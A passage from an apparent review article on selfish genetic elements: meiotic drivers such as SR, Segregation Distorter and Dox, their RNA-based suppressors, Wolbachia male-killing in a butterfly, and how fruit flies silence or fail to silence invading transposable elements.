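A few distorters that go unsuppressed for a long time can raise the average considerably. Suppose that, in the example with θ = 0.04 and equal rates, one distorter in twenty goes unsuppressed for twenty times as long as the rest. The mean delay before suppression nearly doubles, and average distortion rises from 0.02 to 0.04. These long-lived distorters would then account for about half of all the time spent under distortion, so a biologist who found an active distorter at a random moment would be about as likely to find a long-lived one as an ordinary one. Long-lived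 drivers are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the active ones that biologists know.

#### Why *SR* has no known suppressor

Price and colleagues consider five explanations for why no suppressor of *SR* has been found, and find four unlikely. Surveys could have missed a suppressor, but they covered the populations where *SR* is common, which is where a suppressor should have spread. *SR* could be too harmless for selection to favour one, but in laboratory populations it can spread until there are too few males and the population dies out. The species could be poor at evolving suppressors, but its Colombian subspecies has completely suppressed a younger driver. The right mutation may never have occurred, but that would be surprising given populations in the hundreds of thousands, several generations a year and a million years for it to arise.

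The remaining possibility is that *SR* has become very hard to suppress. It lies within a set of inversions, stretches of chromosome that have flipped end to end and so rarely exchange segments with a normal partner. As a result, the more than 2,100 genes there are usually inherited together. If suppressors of *SR* evolved repeatedly in the past, *SR* could have accumulated a mutation that counteracted each one. Suppressors that no longer worked would have disappeared if they reduced fitness, and a new one would have to overcome all of the accumulated mutations at once.

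This would explain why an old driver can be harder to stop than a young one, but so far it is conjecture. Nobody had identified the genes responsible for drive in *SR* when Price and colleagues wrote. They also acknowledge that defences against suppressors that no longer exist are useless, so mutation should gradually disable them, and simpler versions of *SR* should outcompete any whose defences reduce fitness.

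#### Why *SR* has not taken over

*SR* makes up at most about 30% of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border, even though an unsuppressed driver that reaches all of a male's offspring might be expected to replace the normal X. *SR* becomes rarer northwards and is absent in Canada. The pattern within the United States has hardly changed in 80 years.

Price and colleagues attribute this mainly to the harm *SR* does to females with two copies and to females mating with several males. In a recent experiment, females with two copies produced fewer than half as many offspring as other females, although earlier studies of this effect had conflicting results. Because *SR* destroys half of a male's sperm, males that carry it do badly when their sperm compete with those of other males. Multiple mating is more frequent in the north, where *SR* is rarer. In one model, multiple mating alone could not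 hold *SR* at a stable frequency, but it could when *SR* also harmed females.

Multiple mating partly substitutes for a suppressor here, since it reduces what the driver gains without restoring fair meiosis. The *t*-haplotype is limited more simply, because mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version. Neither limit on frequency explains the absence of a suppressor, because if a driver remains at an intermediate frequency for a million years, selection can favour a suppressor throughout that time.

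#### The timing of the killing

Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, consider whether the answer depends on when a driver kills. They model a driver that makes a poison, which reaches neighbouring cells, and an antidote, which stays in the cell that made it. The first division of meiosis separates the partner chromosomes into two sister cells, and the second splits each sister to give four cells.

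If the parent cell makes the poison before the first division, a suppressor elsewhere in the genome is in the same cell as the driver and can always stop it. Selection then favours the suppressor whenever the driver is present.

Killing between sister cells is much harder to suppress. If a male has one copy of the driver and one copy of a suppressor on another chromosome, the two go into the same sister cell in half of his meioses, and the suppressor silences the driver. In the other half they go into opposite cells, and the driver kills the sister that carries the suppressor. Madgwick and Wolf found that a suppressor that blocks both poison and antidote can never spread against such a driver. One that blocks only the poison does better, because cells with both driver and suppressor keep their antidote, but it still cannot always spread while the driver is becoming more common.

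Drivers that kill after the second division are intermediate. A suppressor works against them if it blocks only the poison, but not if it blocks both products.

The model can explain why some drivers spread at first without meeting an effective suppressor. It explains less well how drivers stay at a stable frequency for a long time, because by then a suppressor that blocks only the poison can always invade. An allele at the driver's own position that makes the antidote but no poison can also beat all three kinds of driver. For a driver to last a million years, such mutations would have to be very rare or harmful, but Madgwick and Wolf assume that suppressors do no harm.

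Their model also excludes effects on the sex ratio, which always favour suppression, so it does not directly cover *SR*. They class the *t*-haplotype as killing after both divisions. No ancient driver has been shown to kill between sister cells.

#### Persistence despite suppression

A driver can also last a long time in a population where suppressors are common. Segregation Distorter, a sperm-killing driver in *Drosophila melanogaster*, occurs in most populations worldwide but stays below 10% in each. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025), Chang, Handler and colleagues tested 90 strains from North Carolina against one version of the driver and found suppressors in 52 of them. In males with the driver, one strong suppressor on the X chromosome raised the number of offspring from 104 to 225.

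The North Carolina flies have many suppressors of differing strength, and some flies have none, whereas the populations in Scott and West's model need only one fully effective suppressor. Chang and colleagues suggest that different versions of the driver require different suppressors, which would keep a variety of both in the population. This could explain a driver that is widespread but rare, though not *SR*, which has no known suppressor.

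#### Families that outlive their members

The oldest known drivers have lasted through constant replacement. The *wtf* genes of fission yeast kill spores that do not inherit them. In *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted*, De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues (2022) found related genes in four species whose common ancestor lived about 119 million years ago. In one newly examined species, they deleted seven genes one at a time and showed that at least three were active drivers.

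De Carvalho and colleagues propose that individual *wtf* drivers die out while the family keeps producing new ones. An antidote generally works only against a poison with a very similar sequence. A driver's poison and antidote come from overlapping stretches of the same gene, so a single mutation can change both and create a driver that existing antidotes cannot stop. The genes also copy themselves to new places, and a disabled copy can regain its function through gene conversion, in which one copy of a gene overwrites part of another. *Evolutionary Modes of wtf Meiotic Driver Genes in Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, a survey of nearly 1,000 *wtf* genes from 31 strains of one species, found disabled copies whose function had been restored this way.

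On this account, the family's age doesn't measure the delay before suppression. Each driver may be short-lived, as the parliament of genes predicts, while ρ_D stays high because any existing copy can give rise to the next driver. This account would not explain *SR*, whose chromosome structure and effects have stayed the same for as long as geneticists have studied it.

The timing is uncertain even for the yeast. De Carvalho and colleagues do not know how often *wtf* genes mutate into new drivers, or how often wild yeast cells mate with unrelated partners. A driver has rivals to kill only when unrelated cells mate. The genes might also have lasted because they benefit the yeast in some way. The obvious test would be to delete all of a strain's *wtf* genes, but as of 2022 nobody had reported on such a strain.

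## Genes that cheat in sperm, egg and spore formation, and what silences them

In models of drive, a suppressor is a mutation that switches the driver off. How a suppressor must act inside a cell depends on how the driver gains its extra share of sperm, eggs or spores. Most known drivers kill or weaken sperm that lack them, poison spores that lack them, or move to the side of a dividing cell that will become the egg.

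### How drivers gain their extra share

Segregation Distorter, the sperm killer of *Drosophila melanogaster*, consists of a killer gene and its target, both on chromosome 2. The killer is a shortened extra copy of *RanGAP*, a gene that helps control what enters and leaves the cell nucleus. The target, *Responder*, is a sequence of about 120 DNA letters that most copies of the chromosome repeat hundreds or thousands of times. The killer gene prevents developing sperm with a large block of these repeats from packing their DNA properly, and they die. Chromosomes with the killer gene have few repeats, so the sperm that inherit them survive.

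The fly's own cells may kill the rival sperm. Ridges, Bladen, King and colleagues (2026), in *Selfish chromosomes exploit a germline checkpoint to eliminate competing gametes*, found that selfish chromosomes need a gene called *Overdrive* to eliminate rival sperm, though males without the gene are fertile. *Overdrive* seems to be part of a checkpoint that removes abnormal sperm. If so, a selfish chromosome only has to damage rival sperm enough to trigger the checkpoint.

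The *t*-haplotype of house mice is a block of genes on chromosome 17, held together by five inversions. It impairs the swimming of rival sperm instead of killing them. According to Presgraves and colleagues, at least four of its genes make products that can reach all of a male's developing sperm, where they probably disturb an enzyme that controls how the tail beats. Sperm with the *t*-haplotype also make an altered version of this enzyme, which stays inside them and partly restores their swimming.

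Spore killers use a poison and an antidote. In fission yeast, the poison from a *wtf* gene reaches all four spores that meiosis produces. The spores that inherited the gene are protected by the antidote, which moves the poison into storage compartments. The *Spok* genes of the fungus *Podospora* work on the same principle. They come in four variants. Strains of one *Podospora* species carry different combinations of three of them, so crossing strains with different combinations always kills some spores. Two of the variants lie within a giant transposable element, which has carried them to at least four places in the genome.

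A driver in female meiosis only has to reach the egg, so it can spread without killing the cells that lack it. The maize driver *Ab10* is a version of chromosome 10 with long stretches of repeated DNA called knobs. It also carries genes for kinesins, motor proteins that move along the fibres that pull chromosomes apart. These kinesins pull the knobs quickly to the ends of the dividing cell, which usually places them in the future egg. In mice and monkeyflowers, some chromosomes gain a similar advantage from an enlarged centromere, where the fibres attach.

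These differences affect how a driver can be suppressed. A cell can stop a driver that works through a protein by destroying the RNA that encodes it. An enlarged centromere gains its advantage through the DNA itself, so a suppressor would have to change the proteins that bind to it. Presgraves and colleagues consider the evidence for such changes strong in monkeyflowers.

### *Dox* and a suppressor made from it

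Geneticists discovered one of the best-understood cases by accident, while crossing *Drosophila simulans* from Winters, California, with its sister species *Drosophila sechellia*. Some of the resulting males fathered mostly daughters. Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, traced this to a broken suppressor on chromosome 3, which they named *not much yang*, or *Nmy*. They narrowed its location to about 2,300 DNA letters by screening thousands of chromosomes that had exchanged segments at different points. A working *Nmy* contains two nearly identical 345-letter sequences that run in opposite directions, while the broken version has only one.

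The companion paper, *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* (Tao, Araripe and colleagues, 2007), identified the driver. The team came across an X chromosome that produced normal sex ratios even in males without a working *Nmy*. It was missing 105 DNA letters from a previously unknown gene, which they named *Distorter on the X*, or *Dox*. Males in which both *Dox* and *Nmy* were broken made normal sperm and fathered equal numbers of sons and daughters, so the flies need *Nmy* only because they have *Dox*.

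*Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox*. A cell copied RNA from *Dox* back into DNA and inserted that DNA into another chromosome, leaving short duplicated sequences typical of this process. Part of the copy was later duplicated in the opposite direction. When a cell makes RNA from a gene with this structure, the two repeats in the RNA pair up and fold it into a hairpin.

Silencing then takes two steps, which Vedanayagam (2025) describes in *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis*. The enzyme Dicer-2 cuts the double-stranded part of the hairpin into pieces about 21 letters long. The protein Argonaute-2 then picks up these pieces and uses them to find and destroy any RNA with a matching sequence. Because the hairpin came from *Dox*, the pieces match *Dox* RNA. Tao and colleagues had predicted this mechanism from the DNA sequence, and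 later experiments confirmed it.

### Deleting the suppressors

Crosses with another sister species, *Drosophila mauritiana*, had pointed to a second suppressor, *too much yin* (*Tmy*), which makes a hairpin RNA similar in sequence to that of *Nmy*. Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues (2023), in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, deleted each suppressor separately from the same laboratory strain. Males without *Nmy* were fertile, but about 90% of their offspring were daughters when the flies developed at 18°C. Males without *Tmy* were completely sterile.

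Without *Nmy*, the testes made large amounts of RNA from *Dox* and its close relative *MDox*. Roughly half of the developing sperm had misshapen nuclei, and DNA labelling indicated that these were the sperm with a Y chromosome. Deleting *Tmy* instead activated two other relatives, *PDox1* and *PDox2*, and chromosomes broke apart during meiosis.

To check that these genes caused the damage, the researchers used X chromosomes from two wild strains, MD15 and NS40, that had naturally lost some of the genes.

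| X chromosome | Genes missing from it | Males without *Nmy* | Males without *Tmy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory strain | None | About 90% daughters or more | Sterile |
| MD15 | *Dox* and *MDox* | Equal sex ratio | Sterile |
| NS40 | *Dox* and *PDox2* | Equal sex ratio | Mostly fertile, equal sex ratio |

One would expect this pattern if *Dox* causes the excess of daughters and *PDox2* causes the sterility. The wild chromosomes probably differ from the laboratory one in other genes too, but those differences could explain the pattern only by coincidence.

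*Tmy* also seems to act as a backup to *Nmy* in suppressing *Dox*. At 25°C, males without *Nmy* had only a modest excess of daughters, but the excess was larger when they also lacked one of their two copies of *Tmy*.

Researchers don't yet know how *Dox* harms sperm with a Y chromosome. Part of its protein resembles protamines, the proteins that pack DNA tightly into the sperm head, so it might interfere with packing. But Vedanayagam and colleagues found protamine in the sperm of both males without *Nmy* and males without *Tmy*.

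### Escalation in three sister species

*D. simulans*, *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia* separated only about 250,000 years ago. Presgraves and colleagues count 5 *Dox*-like genes on the X chromosome of *D. simulans* and 12 in each of the other two. More distant relatives have none. Most copies in *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia* have no counterpart at the same position in the other species, which suggests they inserted independently. Each of these two species also has its own hairpin suppressor, which resembles *Tmy*.

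The *Dox* family began before the three species split. Vedanayagam, Lin and Lai found that *Dox* was assembled in steps from pieces of several older genes, including a protamine gene (*Rapid evolutionary dynamics of an expanding family of meiotic drive factors and their hpRNA suppressors*). The founding gene still exists, but *Regulatory logic of endogenous RNAi in silencing de novo genomic conflicts* reports that it has lost the DNA-binding part of its protamine-derived sequence.

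New drivers and new suppressors have accumulated together. Experiments also show directly that a suppressor can fail against a related driver. When Vedanayagam and colleagues tested the hairpins in cultured cells, *Tmy* silenced both *PDox* genes, but *Nmy* silenced neither. Both suppressors can fail against an unrelated driver. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* describes males that inherited working copies of both along with a different driving X, yet 80.5% of their offspring were daughters.

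The history of repeated escape is an inference from these patterns. Nobody has shown that most of the *Dox*-like genes in the sister species can drive, or that any of them spread because it evaded an existing suppressor. Nearly all the copies sit in patches of repeated DNA that make copying errors more likely, so their number could have grown partly without drive. The *PDox* genes are on the X and sterilise males that lack *Tmy*. Sterile males don't pass on their X, so these genes could not have spread through drive with the effect they have now. They may have been milder at first and become more harmful after *Tmy* silenced them.

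The old X-chromosome driver *SR* in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* provides better evidence of escape. In *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed its history and concluded that it had probably gone through a full cycle of drive, suppression and escape. According to the preprint, suppressors that work against the ancestral version of *SR* still exist in the species. This supports the earlier conjecture that *SR* outlasted its suppressors and suggests that the present lack of effective ones is temporary.

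### Segregation Distorter and its many suppressors

A population can resist Segregation Distorter by losing *Responder* repeats or by evolving suppressors. To find out which had happened in North Carolina, Chang and colleagues estimated the number of repeats in their 90 strains and then tested whether Segregation Distorter worked against those strains.

The researchers crossed each wild strain in both directions with a laboratory stock that carried the driver. Sons inherit their X chromosome from their mother, so any of the wild strain's chromosomes could contribute a suppressor when the mother came from that strain. Sons of laboratory mothers instead inherited an X known to have no suppressors. Without suppression, nearly all of the sons' offspring would inherit the driver, so the researchers counted a strain as suppressing it if fewer than 90% did.

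Only two strains had a target that the driver could not attack. Of the other 88, 74 (84%) suppressed the driver when the sons carried the wild strain's X, and 51 (58%) suppressed it when the sons did not. The count of 51 is close to the 52 strains in the study's summary, but it may include a few that had a less sensitive target instead of a true suppressor. The difference between the two crosses shows that suppressors on the X are common, and direct comparisons found signs of an X-linked suppressor in 46 of the strains.

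One strong suppressor on the X roughly doubled the number of offspring of males with the driver, about what would be expected if the driver kills half of a male's sperm and the suppressor saves them. Such a suppressor benefits its carrier immediately, whereas those in Veller's model benefit only their carriers' offspring.

It is less clear why so few strains have lost the target. Chang and colleagues suggest that losing *Responder* repeats reduces fitness, which would make suppressors the better long-term defence. Some suppressors may also be older than the conflict. They are common in Texas populations where the driver is absent, and changes to many different genes can weaken the driver. But the driver could once have been present in Texas, so finding suppressors there does not prove that they are older.

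#### Two versions that kill differently

Small RNAs also affect Segregation Distorter, but they seem to protect the sperm that the driver targets. The *Responder* repeats produce small RNAs, mostly of the kind that silences transposable elements. In *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured these RNAs in the testes of flies with one of two versions of the driver, *SD-Mad* or *SD-5*.

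Males with *SD-Mad* had about half as much *Responder* small RNA as comparable males without a driver. Deleting the killer gene from *SD-Mad* returned the small RNAs to nearly normal levels, and only 54% of offspring then inherited the chromosome. *SD-5* did not reduce the small RNAs, although it has the same killer gene and drives just as strongly.

To test whether the shortage contributes to the killing, the researchers inserted three extra *Responder* repeats into a part of the genome that produces many small RNAs. This raised the level of *Responder* small RNA by roughly 40% and weakened drive by *SD-Mad*, but had no effect on drive by *SD-5*. An earlier version of the insertion, which still contained a fluorescent marker gene, had not weakened either driver. The researchers suspect that the marker changed the kind of RNA produced.

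Another experiment raised *Responder* RNA by removing a gene called *Kipferl*. The share of offspring that inherited *SD-Mad* fell from about 97.5% to 81.5%, and the share that inherited *SD-5* fell from about 100% to 94%. Removing *Kipferl* affects other repeated sequences as well, so this result is less specific than the first.

The two versions therefore seem to kill in partly different ways, which fits Chang and colleagues' suggestion that different versions need different suppressors. Edvalson and colleagues propose that the chromosomes acquired different helper genes, some of which may allow the driver to escape suppression. But nobody has identified the helper genes, and the experiments did not test suppressors from wild populations.

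### Suppressors copied from yeast and maize drivers

In fission yeast, some *wtf* genes descend from complete drivers but have lost the ability to make the poison and now make only the antidote. Spores that inherit one of these antidote-only genes can survive the matching poison. Unlike *Nmy*, these genes do not silence the driver, so the poison still spreads and kills the spores that have neither the driver nor a matching antidote.

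In maize, *Ab10* drives in two ways, one of which depends on a cluster of kinesin genes called *Kindr*. Some chromosomes without the driver carry six broken copies of *Kindr*, arranged in opposite directions much like the repeats in *Nmy*. These copies produce small RNAs that match the working genes. Presgraves and colleagues say these RNAs may silence *Kindr*, but the evidence for suppression is weaker than for *Nmy*, because researchers have deleted *Nmy* and seen the driver return.

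A copy of a driver is a good starting point for a suppressor because it already matches the driver's sequence. It only has to stop making the harmful product, or gain a reversed repeat that makes its RNA fold. But such a suppressor is easy to evade, because a driver whose sequence has changed enough no longer matches it. Not all suppressors arise this way, and nobody yet knows which genes suppress Segregation Distorter.

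### Hidden drivers

A cross can expose a suppressed driver by separating it from its suppressor. The crosses that led to the discovery of *Tmy* replaced part of a *D. simulans* chromosome with the corresponding part from *D. mauritiana*, which has no *Tmy* hairpin. The resulting males were less fertile and fathered too many daughters.

*Nmy* was discovered after a cross between *D. simulans* and *D. sechellia*, when repeated inbreeding produced males with two broken copies of the gene. The broken version was already present in the *D. simulans* strain at a frequency of about 6%, though researchers first assumed it had come from *D. sechellia*. Almost every male in the strain had seemed normal because one working copy is enough to silence *Dox*.

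Hidden drivers may also help to separate species. *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has one subspecies in the United States and another around Bogotá in Colombia. In crosses with Bogotá mothers, a single gene on the Bogotá X chromosome, *Overdrive*, contributes both to the sterility of hybrid sons and to the excess of daughters among their offspring, according to *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*. Selfish chromosomes need this gene to eliminate rival sperm.

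Biologists have probably missed many drivers. In *Drosophila*, they know of more than 20 on the sex chromosomes but only one, Segregation Distorter, on any other chromosome. Part of the difference is real, because the X and Y rarely exchange segments, so a killer gene on the X is unlikely to end up next to its own target. But a shortage of sons is also much easier to notice than a skew in the inheritance of an ordinary chromosome.

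Some hidden drivers are already disappearing. Many wild *D. simulans* have lost *Dox* or *MDox*, as one would expect while *Nmy* silences them.

### The *t*-haplotype and the limits set by harm

The mouse *t*-haplotype has no generally accepted suppressor, so its frequency depends largely on the harm it does. A simple model shows how far the death of mice with two copies can limit it. Suppose that carriers with one copy are healthy, that males pass the *t*-haplotype to a share *m* of their offspring and that females pass it to half. The proportion of adults that carry it then settles at

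1 − √(1/*m* − 1).

If *m* is 0.9, this is two-thirds. At that point, a fifth of all embryos inherit two copies and die, which exactly offsets the advantage in sperm.

In real populations, only 0% to 30% of mice carry the *t*-haplotype. The deaths of mice with two copies can stop it from taking over, but they don't explain why it is so rare. Mice with one copy probably also leave fewer offspring, or small groups may often lose the *t*-haplotype by chance.

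### A butterfly that waited a century for a suppressor

The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* shows how long a population can go without evolving a suppressor, even under extreme selection. The selfish element here is a bacterium, *Wolbachia*, rather than a driver. It lives inside insect cells and passes from mothers to offspring through the egg. It kills sons, which cannot pass it on, so their deaths do not reduce its transmission, and their infected sisters may benefit from less competition.

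Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues (2019), in *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina*, bring together records from three places:

- In Independent Samoa, nearly all females carried the bacterium in 2001, and there were about 100 females for every male. The imbalance had lasted at least a century.
- In Borneo, more than 90% of females were infected for over 80 years before a suppressor spread in the 1970s.
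- In Tahiti, the sex ratio has been extremely skewed since 1930, and no suppressor had appeared by the time of the study.

With about ten generations a year, the populations went at least 800 to 1,000 generations without a suppressor. After one reached Samoa, apparently with a migrant, the sex ratio there rapidly returned to one male per female between 2004 and 2006.

The delay probably had more to do with how rarely a suitable mutation arises than with harm from the suppressor. When males are so rare, each surviving male has very many potential mates. In an earlier model, even very harmful suppressors could start to spread when more than 90% of females were infected.

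Reynolds and colleagues tested whether suppression was slow to evolve because it required changes on several chromosomes. They bred infected females with one set of chromosomes from the Philippines, where the suppressor is universal, and one from a population without it. If the Philippine copy of a chromosome was essential for male survival, every surviving son should have inherited it. All seven sons tested had inherited the Philippine copy of chromosome 25, but no more than five had inherited the Philippine copy of any of the other 29 non-sex chromosomes. In a separate cross, only 8 of 16 surviving sons inherited the Philippine copy of the sex chromosome that both males and females carry.

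Seven sons is a small sample, but even one survivor without a given chromosome shows that males can live without it. Survival therefore doesn't require changes on several chromosomes, though it may require several mutations close together on chromosome 25. In other butterflies and moths, the corresponding region contains *doublesex*, a gene that directs sexual development. If *doublesex* is involved, there may be few mutations that can save males from the bacterium without disrupting their development.

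## Transposable elements: silencing, escape and return

The butterfly populations described above went about a century without a suppressor of male-killing, probably because a suitable mutation is rare. Fruit flies can often silence a new transposable element within a few dozen generations. When the element inserts a copy into a part of the genome that makes silencing RNA, the fly begins to make RNA that matches the element, so it doesn't need a new suppressor gene. By the time the element is silenced, every fly may have dozens of copies, and the silencing doesn't protect other species.

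### The course of an invasion

An invasion starts with horizontal transfer, the passage of DNA between species other than by inheritance. Viruses, parasites and bacteria that live inside insects may carry it. A working copy of an element can begin to multiply if it reaches the cells that will form eggs or sperm and is not lost by chance. Each new copy can produce more, so the number grows roughly exponentially. Most insertions either have no effect on the animal or harm it.

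The flies' main defence against transposable elements depends on piRNAs, small RNAs of 23 to 29 letters that guide proteins to silence these elements in the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Like the hairpin RNAs that silence *Dox*, piRNAs find their targets by matching sequence. Most come from regions called piRNA clusters. *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 142 clusters, which make up roughly 3.5% of its genome. The cell copies a cluster into RNA and cuts that RNA into piRNAs, so an element that lands in a cluster becomes a source of piRNAs against itself. According to the prevailing account, the trap model, an element keeps multiplying until one of its copies lands in a cluster.

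piRNAs act in two places. Inside the nucleus, they guide a protein called Piwi to copies of the element, and the cell packs the DNA there so tightly that it largely stops reading it. Outside the nucleus, two related proteins use piRNAs to find and cut the element's RNA. Each cut by one protein produces a new piRNA that the other can use, so a few piRNAs soon become many. Biologists call this the ping-pong cycle. Mothers also put piRNAs into their eggs, and these restart the cycle in the next generation.

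Silenced copies stay in the genome and pass to offspring like any other DNA. They gradually accumulate mutations, and the element no longer makes new copies to replace those that break. In *Genomes of historical specimens reveal multiple invasions of LTR retrotransposons*, Scarpa, Pianezza and colleagues (2024) describe the likely outcome, in which no copy can move any more. The element then survives only if a working copy has already reached a species that lacked it.

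### The *P*-element in warm and cool flies

The *P*-element is a cut-and-paste element, 2,907 DNA letters long, that encodes a single enzyme, transposase, which moves it. It entered *D. melanogaster* in the twentieth century and later spread from that species to *Drosophila simulans*. Researchers collecting *D. simulans* in Florida in November 2010 by chance sampled the second invasion near its start, when 25% to 44% of the flies had at least one copy.

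*Molecular dissection of a natural transposable element invasion* (2018) followed the descendants of these flies in the laboratory. Three populations of 1,000 lived at temperatures cycling between 18°C and 28°C, and three others at 10°C to 20°C. All six started with about 1.8 copies of the *P*-element per fly. The warm populations averaged 31.7 copies by generation 20, and the number then stayed level for 40 generations. The cool populations had reached only 16.1 copies by generation 40 and were still gaining more.

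In the warm populations, each copy gave rise to about 0.155 new copies per generation, net of losses. At that rate, the number of copies grows 18-fold in twenty generations, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. In the one population that the researchers sampled more often, growth stayed fast until generation 18 and then stopped, rather than slowing gradually as copies accumulated.

The timing suggests that piRNAs stopped the *P*-element from multiplying. At generation 22, the warm populations had about as many piRNAs against it as flies typically have against their older elements. The cool populations had less than a hundredth of that amount, but reached about four-fifths of it by generation 54. Shortened, defective copies can also hold back the *P*-element, but at least 87% of the copies in the warm populations were still full length when it stopped multiplying.

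A very active *P*-element can prevent a fly's ovaries from developing. In the warm populations, 2% to 5% of ovaries were abnormal at generation 114, compared with 12% to 55% in the cool ones at generation 57. The cool population with the fewest piRNAs had the most abnormal ovaries. *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans* (Paulouskaya, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) found no such relationship, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

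The trap model can be checked against the number of copies. If piRNA clusters make up 3.5% of the *D. simulans* genome too, and the *P*-element inserts at random, 31.7 copies should include about 1.1 in clusters. The 2018 study interprets the plateau similarly, as the point at which every fly has at least one copy in a cluster, usually at different sites in different flies. But the researchers found only 0.16 cluster copies per fly. Their method would have missed many rare insertions, so the true number was probably higher. Alternatively, some copies outside the clusters may have started to produce piRNAs.

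Even when silencing succeeds, the genome ends up larger. The warm populations gained about 46,000 letters per genome, or 0.03%, before the *P*-element stopped spreading. If each of the roughly 120 families of transposable elements in *D. simulans* had spread for as long before being silenced, they would together make up 3.4% of the genome, which is between a quarter and all of the species' transposable DNA.

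### When silencing fails to start

The same element can have a very different effect if the defence does not form. In *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations may fail to establish an effective piRNA-based host defense*, Selvaraju, Wierzbicki and Kofler (2024) injected the *P*-element into embryos of *Drosophila erecta*, a species that had never had it. They set up three populations of 250 flies and followed them for more than 50 generations.

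In two populations, piRNAs against the *P*-element became abundant around generation 20, and its spread slowed sharply. The third population never developed an effective defence. By generation 48, it had 302 copies per fly, compared with about 54 and 74 in the other two. After generation 62, too few females emerged to sustain the third population under the experimental conditions, and the researchers rescued it by crossing its females with males that had no *P*-element.

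The third population had at least two insertions in piRNA clusters by about generation 20 and 74 by generation 51. Its ping-pong cycle worked normally against other transposable elements but never started against the *P*-element, so the few matching piRNAs did not multiply.

The two successful populations are also hard to explain by cluster insertions alone. When flies have different insertions, they need an average of about four each for nearly all offspring to inherit at least one. Even then, about 2% of flies would have none if the insertions were independent. The successful populations had no more than a tenth of the required number, and no single insertion had spread to every fly.

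To find out what the third population lacked, the researchers crossed it with the other two in both directions. Daughters of the two kinds of cross had largely the same genes, but the ping-pong cycle targeted the *P*-element only in those whose mothers came from a defended population. Something in the egg, probably piRNAs, must therefore cause this difference. Mothers can pass on the defence once it has started, but what starts it the first time is unclear.

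Selvaraju and colleagues propose that silencing takes two steps. First, an insertion in a cluster, or another source of small RNA, produces a few piRNAs, and then a separate event starts the ping-pong cycle. One failure in three populations is too little evidence to estimate how often the second step fails in nature, where migrants from a defended population could also bring piRNAs. The researchers lost close control of population sizes after generation 34 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the failure was apparent before then, and the crosses make a genetic accident in the third population an unlikely cause.

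#### Defective copies that stop the rest

The *P*-element can also stop spreading without piRNAs. Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, repeated the experiment with *D. melanogaster* for 100 generations. Two of the three populations developed piRNAs and levelled off at 40 to 52 copies per fly. The third levelled off at about 14, although it had almost no matching piRNAs and still expressed the element's genes.

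Only about 2% of the *P*-element copies in that population were full length, compared with 50% and 58% in the other two. The rest had lost part of their middle. A shortened copy cannot make working transposase, but it can still move by using the enzyme that full-length copies make, so it is parasitic on them. Some shortened copies also make a truncated protein that blocks the sites where transposase attaches. There were signs in both earlier experiments that shortened copies move more readily than full-length ones, which would help them to outnumber the full-length copies.

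At least 6 of 11 flies sampled from this population at generation 98 had no full-length copy. Such a population may resist a new invasion by the *P*-element, but it has almost no copies left that could invade another species.

The following table compares the three experiments, with all figures converted to copies per fly.

| Population | Copies per fly | Generation | What limited the *P*-element |
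|---|---|---|---|
| *D. simulans*, warm (average of three) | 32 | 20 | piRNAs |
| *D. simulans*, cool (average of three) | 16 | 40 | Still spreading |
| *D. erecta*, two populations | 54 and 74 | 48 | piRNAs |
| *D. erecta*, third population | 302 | 48 | No effective defence |
| *D. melanogaster*, two populations | 40 to 52 | From about 35–40 | piRNAs |
| *D. melanogaster*, third population | 14 | From about 35–40 | Probably defective copies |

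### Horizontal transfer as a way out of decay

A silenced element can persist without overcoming the defence if a copy reaches a species that has no matching piRNAs, much as a company can move to a jurisdiction with looser rules. The original host's piRNAs probably do not travel with the element. In the new species, the element can multiply until that species silences it too.

Biologists used to infer most such transfers from indirect signs, such as a nearly identical element in two distantly related species. For *D. melanogaster*, they can now compare flies collected at different dates, including museum specimens about 200 years old. In *Spatiotemporal Tracking of Three Novel Transposable Element Invasions in Drosophila melanogaster*, Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues (2025) looked for sequences that were present in recently collected flies but missing from old ones. This method does not require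 a list of known elements, and it revealed three previously unnoticed invasions. Eight were already known, bringing the total to 11 in two centuries. Together they added about a million letters of DNA, or roughly 1%, to the fly's genome.

*The ongoing invasion of the endogenous retrovirus Kuruka in natural Drosophila melanogaster populations* (Pianezza, Saadain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a twelfth element, *Kuruka*, was still spreading in 2021.

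| Element | When it spread in *D. melanogaster* | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| *Blood*, *Opus*, *412* | 1850–1933 | *D. simulans* or a close relative |
| *Tirant*, *I*-element | 1933–1950 | *D. simulans* or a close relative |
| *Hobo* | About 1950 | *D. simulans* or a close relative |
| *P*-element | 1950–1980 | *Drosophila willistoni* group |
| *Spoink* | 1983–1993 | *D. willistoni* group |
| *McLE* | 1990–2000 | *D. willistoni* group |
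| *Souslik* | 2009–2012 | *D. simulans* |
| *Transib1* | 2013–2016 | *D. simulans* |
| *Kuruka* | From 2010 | Probably *D. erecta* |

*Kuruka* may be the clearest example of escape. The genome of *D. erecta*, its likely source, contains a single copy, which lies inside a piRNA cluster and seems to be silent. If that species was the source, even one silenced copy was enough to start an invasion elsewhere. The transfer could have begun outside the reproductive organs, in cells where the piRNA pathway is usually inactive. However, the source may have been another species or an unsampled population of *D. erecta*.

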